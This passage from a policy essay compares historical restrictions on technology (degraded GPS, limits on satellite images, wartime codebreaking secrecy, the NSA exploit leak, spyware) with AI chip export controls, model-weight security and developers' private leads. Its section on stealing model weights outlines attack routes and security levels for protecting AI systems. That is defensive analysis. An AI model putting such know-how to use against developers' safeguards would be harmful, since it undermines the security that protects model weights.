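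The order of events favours the first view. The government is unlikely to have fought for Clipper, then for key recovery, and then against Bernstein until 1999 if the agencies had been content with their other methods. It made concessions after each defeat or round of industry complaints. Dual_EC came after the controls had ended, so it looks more like an attempt to regain lost access than a reason for giving that access up.

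The other methods probably explain why the United States could accept the defeat and did not try to restore the old controls after the attacks of September 2001. Breaking into one person's computer takes more effort than reading weakly encrypted traffic in bulk, but it may be enough for an agency that knows whom it wants to watch. Much of the traffic also stayed readable for years, since fewer than half of the web pages people loaded in 2015 used encryption.

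The controls did give the agencies more time. A determined foreigner could get strong encryption from 1991, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and until the late 1990s that usually meant a 40-bit key or no encryption at all. However, the people most likely to get PGP were those with something to hide, whose messages the government most wanted to read.

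## Satellite navigation, satellite images and intelligence tools

Under the encryption rules of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners weaker versions of their software. The US military also offered a weaker version of its satellite navigation, but gave it to everyone outside the armed forces and their partners, including American civilians.

### The degraded GPS signal

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. The satellites broadcast one signal for anyone and another for the US armed forces and their partners. The designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10, but tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s the US military's Joint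 Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon first chose a limit of 500 metres, then changed it to 100 in 1983.

The deliberate degradation, called Selective Availability, began on 25 March 1990. The satellites' clocks ran slightly wrong, and the satellites could also send false data about their orbits. A radio signal covers 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error was enough to make a receiver miscalculate its position. Military receivers used encryption keys to remove the errors.

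With the errors the Pentagon had added, civilian receivers were accurate to within 100 metres about 95% of the time. Without those errors, they would have been accurate to within 30 metres equally often, compared with 21 metres for military receivers. Most of the military's advantage in accuracy therefore came from the added errors.

The restriction sometimes hampered the US military itself. During the Gulf War of 1991 and the first operations in Haiti in 1994, US forces didn't have enough military receivers, so the Pentagon turned off the errors in the civilian signal, which also gave the better signal to anyone they were fighting.

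Civilians had also found a way around the errors, called differential GPS. A receiver at a known spot, such as a lighthouse, calculates how wrong each satellite's signal is and broadcasts corrections. If a satellite seems 40 metres farther from the lighthouse than it really is, a nearby ship subtracts 40 metres from its own measured distance to that satellite, without needing the military's keys. The corrections also remove most natural errors, so by 1995 several of these systems were accurate to almost 1 metre, much more accurate than an ordinary military receiver. Civilian agencies of the American government, including the Coast Guard, were building some of them.

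The Pentagon replied that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which takes less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The National Research Council committee disagreed. An enemy could set up a small station in less than an hour and make it hard to detect, and any enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could probably manage that. Someone who only wanted to terrorise a city didn't need accuracy better than 100 metres. The committee recommended turning the errors off immediately, keeping the encrypted military signal, and jamming the civilian signal wherever American troops were fighting.

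President Clinton promised in 1996 to end the degradation of GPS signals by 2006, and ended it on the night of 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave transport safety, science and commerce as reasons, and said threat assessments had found that the change would have minimal impact on national security. Existing receivers became more accurate at once, without modification. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that at a monitoring station in Kentucky with a very good receiver, 95% of readings fell within 45.0 metres of the true position on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gave the official prediction for ordinary users, an improvement from 100 metres to 20.

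The degradation had therefore kept the more accurate signal from everyone without military keys for just over ten years, though people who paid for differential GPS got around it much sooner. Ending it would help commerce, and the government had little to lose because differential GPS already corrected the errors. By then the military could also deny GPS in a single region instead of degrading it for the whole world. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature. *Selective Availability*, an official explanation, describes this as making the decision to stop permanent. By then the European Union had begun building its own system, Galileo, partly so that it wouldn't depend on a signal the American military controlled.

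The military still has its own encrypted signals, which are harder for an enemy to imitate. A newer one, M-code, is also harder to jam. Future satellites will be able to concentrate M-code's power on a war zone, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Accuracy is no longer the main benefit of the military signals, since civilians who use correction services can get better accuracy than the military, according to the government's *GPS Accuracy* page.

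The military has been slow to use this advantage. The first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, but delays to receivers and ground equipment still prevented widespread use in 2024, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO now expects the armed forces to finish installing secure receivers in 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026).

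### Limits on satellite images

The American government also limited the resolution of the satellite images that companies could sell. Resolution is the size of the smallest object a satellite can distinguish. At a resolution of 10 metres, a car is less than half a pixel long. At half a metre it is about nine pixels long, and at a quarter of a metre about 18.

Spy satellites began as a secret of the United States and the Soviet Union. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) reports that the United States restricted civilian images to a resolution of about 10 metres or worse when it launched Landsat, a civilian satellite for studying the Earth, in 1972. The CIA studied whether China could use even Landsat's blurry images to aim missiles.

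| Date | Sharpest images American companies could sell | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 m | None |
| 1994 | About 1 m, with a licence | French images at 10 m, Russian at about 6 m |
| 2001 | 0.5 m, after a 24-hour delay | Russian images at 1.5 m |
| 2014 | 0.25 m | Several countries planning 0.3 m satellites |
| 2020 | Temporary limits, mainly on abilities nobody else sells | Many foreign suppliers |

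France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold images to anyone, including the Pentagon. The Soviet Union soon began selling pictures from its own military satellites. In March 1994, a secret directive let American companies compete, partly because the government recognised that foreign companies didn't have to follow its limits. The first of these American commercial satellites, Ikonos, began taking pictures at a resolution of 0.82 metres in 1999. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that an American-Russian venture was already selling images at 1.5 metres by then. American spy satellites had taken pictures as sharp as Ikonos's since the mid-1960s, more than 30 years before the public could buy them.

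In early 2001 the owner of Ikonos got a licence to sell half-metre images from a future satellite. Cole (2001), in *Space*, reported that the company would have to wait 24 hours before delivering each image, so that nobody could use it to target moving troops. The half-metre limit lasted 13 years. By the end, the American company DigitalGlobe had two satellites with sharper resolutions, 0.41 and 0.46 metres, and had to blur their images before selling them, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. The company argued that it was at a disadvantage because a few countries were planning 0.3-metre satellites, Spaceflight Now reported. In June 2014 the US government relaxed the limit to 0.25 metres, but DigitalGlobe could not sell the sharpest images from its next satellite until that satellite had been working for six months.

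Since 2020 the rules have tied restrictions to what competitors offer. If no other supplier has an ability, the government can restrict it for up to three years to give the military time to prepare. It must then lift the restriction unless the defence or foreign secretary personally asks for an extension. In July 2023 it removed 39 such restrictions, many of them on radar images, which satellites can take at night and through clouds. A few stayed at the defence secretary's request, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that this showed the government could adapt to "changing international competition".

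The best images remain secret. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch site, and independent analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres, much sharper than commercial satellite images.

### Switching off the pictures in wartime

The American government can also order companies to stop taking or selling pictures of a particular place, a power called shutter control. Companies and news organisations have argued that this would violate the constitution's protection of the press. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the government avoided a court case by buying exclusive rights to all of Ikonos's pictures of the war zone for 30 days, and then for another 30. In a report for Congress, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, Rowberg (2002) warned that both shutter control and exclusive purchases would become less effective as foreign satellites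 multiplied.

The war with Iran in 2026 tested this warning. From April, American companies withheld pictures of the region at the government's request, because officials feared that Iran would use them to find American troops. But in May The Washington Post counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the newspaper's reporters located 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free pictures from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellite.

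Iran therefore had satellite pictures from somewhere, but pictures published after an attack don't show how quickly it could get them. Speed matters a lot for hitting a ship or a parked aircraft, but very little for hitting a building. The United States asked the European Union for help on 26 May, and in July the EU began delaying its own satellite pictures of parts of the region by 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

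Planet, one of the main American suppliers, restored Middle East images in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon in November, according to a New York Times report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). The other main supplier, Vantor, attributed its restrictions to its own policies. Both companies depend heavily on government contracts, so officials may not need shutter control to get images withheld.

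Withholding satellite images seems to have hurt journalists and aid organisations more than the Iranian government. Free European images can confirm that a building is gone, but investigators often need sharper ones to identify the building or the weapon that hit it. Images from early in the war had revealed American strikes on civilian targets, so the American government had a reason to withhold such images besides protecting its troops.

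### Bletchley Park

The public knew that GPS had a military signal and that spy satellites existed, but intelligence agencies have kept the existence of some of their tools secret. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of Germany's secret radio traffic, including messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. By 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked for the British operation.

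Few commanders saw the decoded messages. Special units delivered them and made sure nobody kept copies. Before attacking a supply ship they had located from them, the British often sent out a plane for the Germans to see, so that they would think it had found the ship. Germany used Enigma until the end of the war.

The codebreaking stayed secret from the public for 29 years after the war, until the former intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Books in Poland and France had already revealed part of the story, and the British government reluctantly let him publish.

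The secret lasted that long partly because the people who knew it had signed the Official Secrets Act and had nothing to sell. Nobody outside needed to know it either, unlike public-key cryptography, which online shops needed. The government also had a practical reason to stay silent, since other countries kept using similar machines after the war.

But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded messages to Soviet intelligence, so Stalin's government knew about the British codebreaking more than 30 years before the British public did.

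The secrecy also covered Colossus, an electronic computer that Bletchley Park used from 1944 against a more complicated German cipher. After the war the British dismantled most of the machines, and their builders couldn't tell employers or investors what they had done. The secrecy did not hold back computing for long, because American engineers unveiled ENIAC, a more flexible machine, in February 1946. For decades the Americans got credit for building the first electronic computer.

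### A stolen stockpile

Intelligence agencies break into computers through software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The NSA stockpiled such flaws, along with programs called exploits that use them to attack computers. One exploit, EternalBlue, could take over a Windows computer across a network without anyone clicking anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

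In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. Like model weights, the exploit could be copied as a file, so anyone could copy it once it was published.

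The first big attack, WannaCry, came 28 days later. It encrypted people's files and demanded a few hundred dollars to release them. The American and British governments blamed it on North Korea. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments and the government put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage go up to $4 billion. It might have been worse if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not registered a web address in the program's code, which turned out to stop it from spreading.

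NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread around the world through companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, the drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

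The NSA's exploit was only partly responsible for this. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected, which let it spread to machines that had Microsoft's patch. The patch had been available for two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed it. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have had it in 2017.

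The NSA had probably lost its exclusive use of some tools before the leak. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, perhaps after the NSA had attacked Chinese computers with them. When an agency uses an exploit, the target may be able to copy it, whereas the other side can't learn how to build a spy satellite from its pictures.

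### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, after the two attacks. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies then have five working days to agree or object. If they disagree, a board of representatives from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Pentagon, tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't.

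The board considers how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If it keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider that decision every year.

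The chance of rediscovery is probably the hardest of these to judge. The RAND Corporation studied a private collection of exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws each year. Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier, using public records, estimated 15% to 20% a year. Over five years, about as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, the first rate gives a 25% chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw, and the second gives 56% to 67%. Both estimates predate AI models that can find flaws by the thousand. Such models should make rediscovery faster.

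The process has a large gap because agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought or received under an agreement forbidding disclosure. A seller can therefore keep a flaw out of the review by requiring such an agreement. Outsiders also can't check much of what the board does. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but not how long it had used them before disclosing them. The government later reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had considered in an earlier year and kept secret, but it did not report how many it was still keeping. An agency can disclose most flaws and still keep the few most dangerous ones, such as EternalBlue.

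### Spyware for sale

A government without skilled hackers can buy spyware from a private company. The best-known supplier is NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010. Its program Pegasus takes over a phone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything, and lets the customer read messages and switch on the microphone. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 to set up the system and $650,000 to spy on ten phones. Almost any government can afford those prices. The Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023.

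NSO sells only to government agencies, and it needs export licences from Israel's defence ministry. It says its customers use Pegasus against terrorists and serious criminals. But the customers choose the targets, and researchers have found evidence of Pegasus attacks on journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, first identified the program in 2016, after Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, sent the group suspicious text messages.

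The suppliers' skills often come from state agencies. An agency can restrict access to its files, but its staff still know how to do the work when they leave. Many Israeli spyware developers learned their trade in military intelligence. In 2021, three former members of American intelligence agencies and the armed forces agreed to pay the US government about $1.7 million for having helped an Emirati company hack phones and computers.

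Spyware also spreads beyond the governments that buy it. In 2015 someone stole and published the files of Hacking Team, an Italian supplier, and criminals were using some of its exploits within days. In 2024 Google reported that Russian state hackers had used exploits identical or very similar to ones from NSO and another supplier, Intellexa. Apple and Google had already fixed the flaws, so the exploits worked only on phones that had not been updated.

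The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 it barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. The blacklist damaged NSO's business, but other companies still sold spyware. By then, dozens of governments could buy the ability to hack phones, which had once required an intelligence agency with its own specialists.

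Ordinary criminals and private citizens still can't normally buy Pegasus. Export licences, the price and the need for continuing support keep most of them out. Customers rely on NSO for new exploits as Apple and Google fix old flaws, so the company can cut off a government that misuses the program, and says it has done so several times.

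## What decided the historical cases and which of those conditions hold for AI

More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons, but anyone with a phone has strong encryption. The table compares six of the historical cases on conditions that might explain why some restrictions held and others failed.

| Case | Physical chokepoint | Cost of copying | Independent discovery | Civilian demand | Can outsiders detect it? | Only supplier? | How long the restriction held |
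|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb material | Very high | Yes, though spies helped | For reactors, not bombs | Tests, and often plants | Until 1949 | Since 1945, against most states |
| Strong encryption | None | Almost nothing | Within 7 years | Very high by the late 1990s | Partly | No | Until 2000, with many leaks |
| Accurate GPS | Satellites | Low, using corrections | Yes, of corrections | High | Rarely | Not of corrections | 10 years, with workarounds |
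| Sharp satellite images | Satellites and rockets | High for satellites, low for pictures | Yes | Moderate | Satellites yes, users no | No, after 1986 | Loosened from 1994, but the best are still secret |
| Wartime codebreaking | Machines and trained staff | Low for decoded messages | Yes, by Poland first | None | Rarely | No | 29 years from the public |
| NSA exploits | None | Almost nothing | Fairly likely within 5 years | None | Sometimes | Not for long | About 5 years for EternalBlue |

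Independent discovery happened or was fairly likely in every case, so it can't explain much of the difference in outcomes. The bomb stayed scarce mainly because outsiders could not copy the material for it. The codebreaking stayed secret partly because hardly anyone outside government had a use for it. Restrictions were least effective when many customers wanted the technology and someone abroad would supply it, as with encryption and satellite images.

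Control of a physical chokepoint worked only if people could not get around it. The Pentagon controlled every GPS satellite, but a cheap correction station could restore the accuracy it withheld. Detection helped only when someone was able to act on it. The United States discovered South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear plans in time to stop them, but it also detected North Korea's programme and did not stop it.

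A monopoly seems to have mattered less than what other suppliers wanted. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, but the Soviet Union did not want many more nuclear states either, and the two countries drafted much of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Foreign suppliers of encryption and satellite images, by contrast, wanted customers.

Six cases are very few for comparing six conditions, which would have 64 possible combinations even if each were a yes or no. Chokepoints are also easier to identify once the outcome is known. In 1946 experts would have listed uranium ore, which turned out to be plentiful. The table also leaves out secrets that agencies still keep, such as a codebreaking method that one agency might have had to itself since 1990, so the cases probably make secrecy look less durable than it is.

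### Chips as the scarce input

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. Every running copy of a model needs them, and very few companies can make them. But chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium does, and a chip that has been running a bookkeeping model can be switched to a hacking model.

Training a strong model also takes fewer chips than many people thought. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and might reach 40% of that in training. At that speed, 10,000 of them would finish 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million, which many companies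 and most governments could afford.

Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raises this as a concern because many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply to that post notes that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, such as Fable and Mythos. Still, Forethought's proposed treaty limit of 10^27 operations would have been at least ten times too high to cover most Claude models of 2026. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks even a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June.

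However, the final training run is a small part of a leading developer's spending. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times the cost of the run in the example. Much of the rest goes on experiments to find out what works. A follower who learns the results can skip many of these experiments, so a shortage of chips is probably a bigger obstacle to leading than to following.

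Chips also limit how many copies of a model can run at once. The processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000. If a machine with those processors could run 50 copies of an AGI, one machine might be enough for a criminal gang, but a government that wanted 100,000 copies to work as engineers would need 2,000 machines, with $512 million worth of processors. Serving the public is also expensive. Paying customers took up to 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, serving them cost up to $2.7 billion that quarter.

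A country that controls the supply of chips can limit how much AI its rivals use, even when it can't stop them from having a good model. This is weaker than the control governments have over fissile material, because a state or group without it can't build a nuclear bomb.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of closed models, according to JD Supra. The controls on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so they would not have covered most of the Claude models released the following year. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system.

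In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had been expected to refuse licences, but could now decide case by case, provided that the United States had enough of the chips and an American laboratory had tested them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

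Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance. An H200 rates about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Running constantly at 40% of their top speed, they would take about a year to do 10^25 operations and ten years to do 10^26. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company could presumably rent smaller amounts from several separate ones.

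The same rule requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going to China.

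The November rule also formally abolished the export category for model weights, although the government has detailed rules for chips. It can still restrict a particular model, as the June directive on Fable 5 showed.

So far the chip controls have not kept Chinese open models more than several months behind the best closed ones. They may have done more to limit how many model copies and experiments Chinese companies can run. They also encourage China to make its own chips, much as American control of GPS encouraged Europe to build Galileo. If China succeeds, the controls will matter much less.

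### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of training it. According to RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, the thief then needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company that worked on the RAND study, counts 38 distinct methods of attack.

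The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes them easier to protect. Two terabytes would take about two days to copy over a 100-megabit connection and six months over a one-megabit connection. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its data centre has more time to notice a theft. Staff and software can also use the weights without being able to read or copy all of them.

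RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 stops most routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those states' top-priority attacks.

Developers don't publicly say which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic has said its standard makes it highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but this is not a promise to keep out the best state hackers. Google DeepMind has recommended controls ranging from about level 2 to level 4, with level 4 for AI that does AI research with almost no human involvement. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the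 leading companies at roughly level 3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group apparently used the model but did not get its weights.

Work on level 5 is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of the requirements, assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

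If an AGI developer were still at level 3, it could probably keep its system from the public and from most criminals, but perhaps not from China. Bletchley Park likewise kept its work secret from the British public but not from Soviet spies.

### Discovery, demand and detection

Independent discovery has been much faster in AI than in cryptography, with open models matching closed ones in months instead of years. Methods are also hard to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some useful techniques, whereas nobody can memorize a model's weights.

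Civilian demand is probably stronger for AI than it was in any of the six historical cases, and civilian uses are harder to separate from dangerous ones. Hospitals wanted isotopes and had no use for a bomb, but banks and thieves both want a model that is good at finding software flaws.

Large AI projects are easier for outsiders to detect than small ones. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see it. But a machine with eight chips fits in a cupboard, and nobody can watch what its owner does with a downloaded model.

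The United States and its allies supply nearly all of the best chips, but other countries also supply strong models, so the American government has a much better chance of restricting hardware than models. Models could become easier to restrict if China also stopped its companies from publishing weights. The nuclear case suggests that rivals can agree to keep a technology from third parties while still competing with each other.

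### Weapon, encryption or electricity

Much of the dispute about access to AGI concerns which earlier technology it resembles. Aschenbrenner compares it to the atomic bomb, which suggests that the government would take it over and civilian versions would come later. The comparison fits best if a short lead in AI could decide a war. It fits less well in that people can copy model weights and businesses want to use the same system as the army.

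The American government also buys many military necessities from private industry. Its bombers need steel, electricity and jet engines, but it never set up a secret program like the Manhattan Project to generate electricity. It can protect the designs and the last steps of production while ordinary companies make most of the inputs. It could treat AGI the same way if turning a general model into a weapon took secret data, special software and trained staff. But if the model could plan and carry out an attack by itself, the government would mainly have to protect the model itself. Mythos Preview completed two simulated cyberattacks, so a model that can attack by itself looks realistic, at least for hacking.

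People who compare AI to encryption expect controls to restrict law-abiding users and fail against everyone else, because foreigners will publish equivalents. Open-weight models fit this well, but AI can also help attackers, whereas encryption mainly protects its users. Encryption also runs on almost any computer, and a good method stays useful for decades. RSA, which dates from 1977, still works with long enough keys. A copied AI model needs expensive chips to do a lot of work, and it may be well behind the best models within a year. Users of an open copy of an AGI could therefore be much weaker than its developer, even if the copy was the best model when they downloaded it.

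Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison with electricity, which suggests that companies will sell AGI widely and governments will be large customers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason for governments to want this. He calls electricity a general-purpose technology because people can use it in many kinds of work, and argues that a country gains more from adopting such technologies widely than from having them first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* contrasts this argument with the common view that a country becomes dominant by almost monopolising innovation in a few leading industries.

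Ding's examples include Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution, which he attributes in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* to the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the whole economy. In his account, Britain got ahead of the Netherlands and France because it used these advances more widely. Many people instead attribute its lead to the cotton industry.

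Suppose one country has an AI that doubles a worker's output, but lets only 5% of its workers use it. Another has a weaker AI that raises output by 30%, and half of its workers use it. If all workers produced the same amount before, the first country's output grows by 5% and the second's by 15%.

This gives a government a good reason to let its own businesses use strong AI, but not to supply rivals or give everyone the best system. The first country could let half its workers use the weaker AI, keep the stronger one for the 5%, and still be ahead of the second. Ding's argument is therefore compatible with a restricted core system and a good public version.

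The comparison with electricity works less well for research and conflict. Unlike electricity, an AGI could help design a better version of itself or break into another country's computers. Ding's theory also concerns changes that took decades, because people had to train engineers and rebuild factories. If an AGI could do much of that work itself, a country might adopt it within a few years, and getting it first could matter more than it did with earlier technologies.

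## Whether developers' private lead will grow as AI does AI research

AI developers now use their newest models to speed up their own research, and everyone else gets those models later. If research keeps getting faster, outsiders could fall further behind each year even if the wait for each model does not get longer.

Only the companies have a full record of their internal leads. The table collects some cases with known dates.

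| Model | Evidence | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023 | Up to 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put its training 9 to 12 months earlier | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
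| OpenAI's mathematics model | It reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and OpenAI planned to hold it back for months | Some months, if OpenAI kept to its plan |
| An internal Claude model | It solved a famous problem on 16 October 2026 | At least 24 days |

Only the release and announcement dates are firm. OpenAI spent part of the seven months before GPT-4's release adjusting and testing it, so its staff did not have the finished model for all of that time. Amodei did not say whether he meant the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024 or the better version it released in October. The figure for o3 is probably too low, because OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it.

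*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the October 2026 case, in which an internal Claude model found the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released 24 days later. If it was a stronger model, Anthropic had still not released it seven weeks later, in early December.

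These cases give no sign that leads are getting longer. But outsiders usually learn about a private model only when its developer releases it or announces a result, so the table would omit any model that a company has kept secret.

### How a constant lead can hide a growing gap

Epoch AI's general index gives a rough way to convert months to capability. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Other models had improved by only 6 points a year.

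At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. If progress doubles in speed, the same lead is 9.3 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People who depend on open-weight models wait longer. If the developer releases its model after four months and a comparable open model follows six months later, they are ten months behind the developer's staff.

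| Pace of progress | Worth of 4 months | Worth of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2 points | 5 points |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 11.7 points |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 points | 23.3 points |

The last figure roughly equals the gap on the index between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart. Equal gaps on the index may not mean equal gains in usefulness, but few people would choose GPT-4 for work that GPT-5 can do.

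Epoch AI's measurements of open models don't seem to fit this arithmetic. In early 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months, but the gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) instead of the expected 4.7. In an earlier Epoch AI comparison, the lag was three months and the gap was about 7 points, also larger than expected.

Much of the difference in 2026 comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. If an open model has to score higher to count as caught up, the lag is six months, equivalent to 7 points at the usual pace.

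The rest could come from progress arriving in jumps. When GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026, it was the best open model, with a score of 150.9. That was just above GPT-5 Pro, the best closed model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, GLM-5.1 was therefore 140 days behind, which would be expected to produce a gap of 5.4 points. But the best closed model in April scored 7.7 points more than GLM-5.1. The best closed score had risen 5.5 points since Gemini 3 Pro's release, about as expected, and the other 2.2 points were the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's score and GLM-5.1's.

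If progress speeds up and companies keep releasing models at the same intervals, the jumps in capability between public models will get bigger. The public might see a sudden improvement that a company's staff saw happen steadily.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure had been under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings for the estimate.

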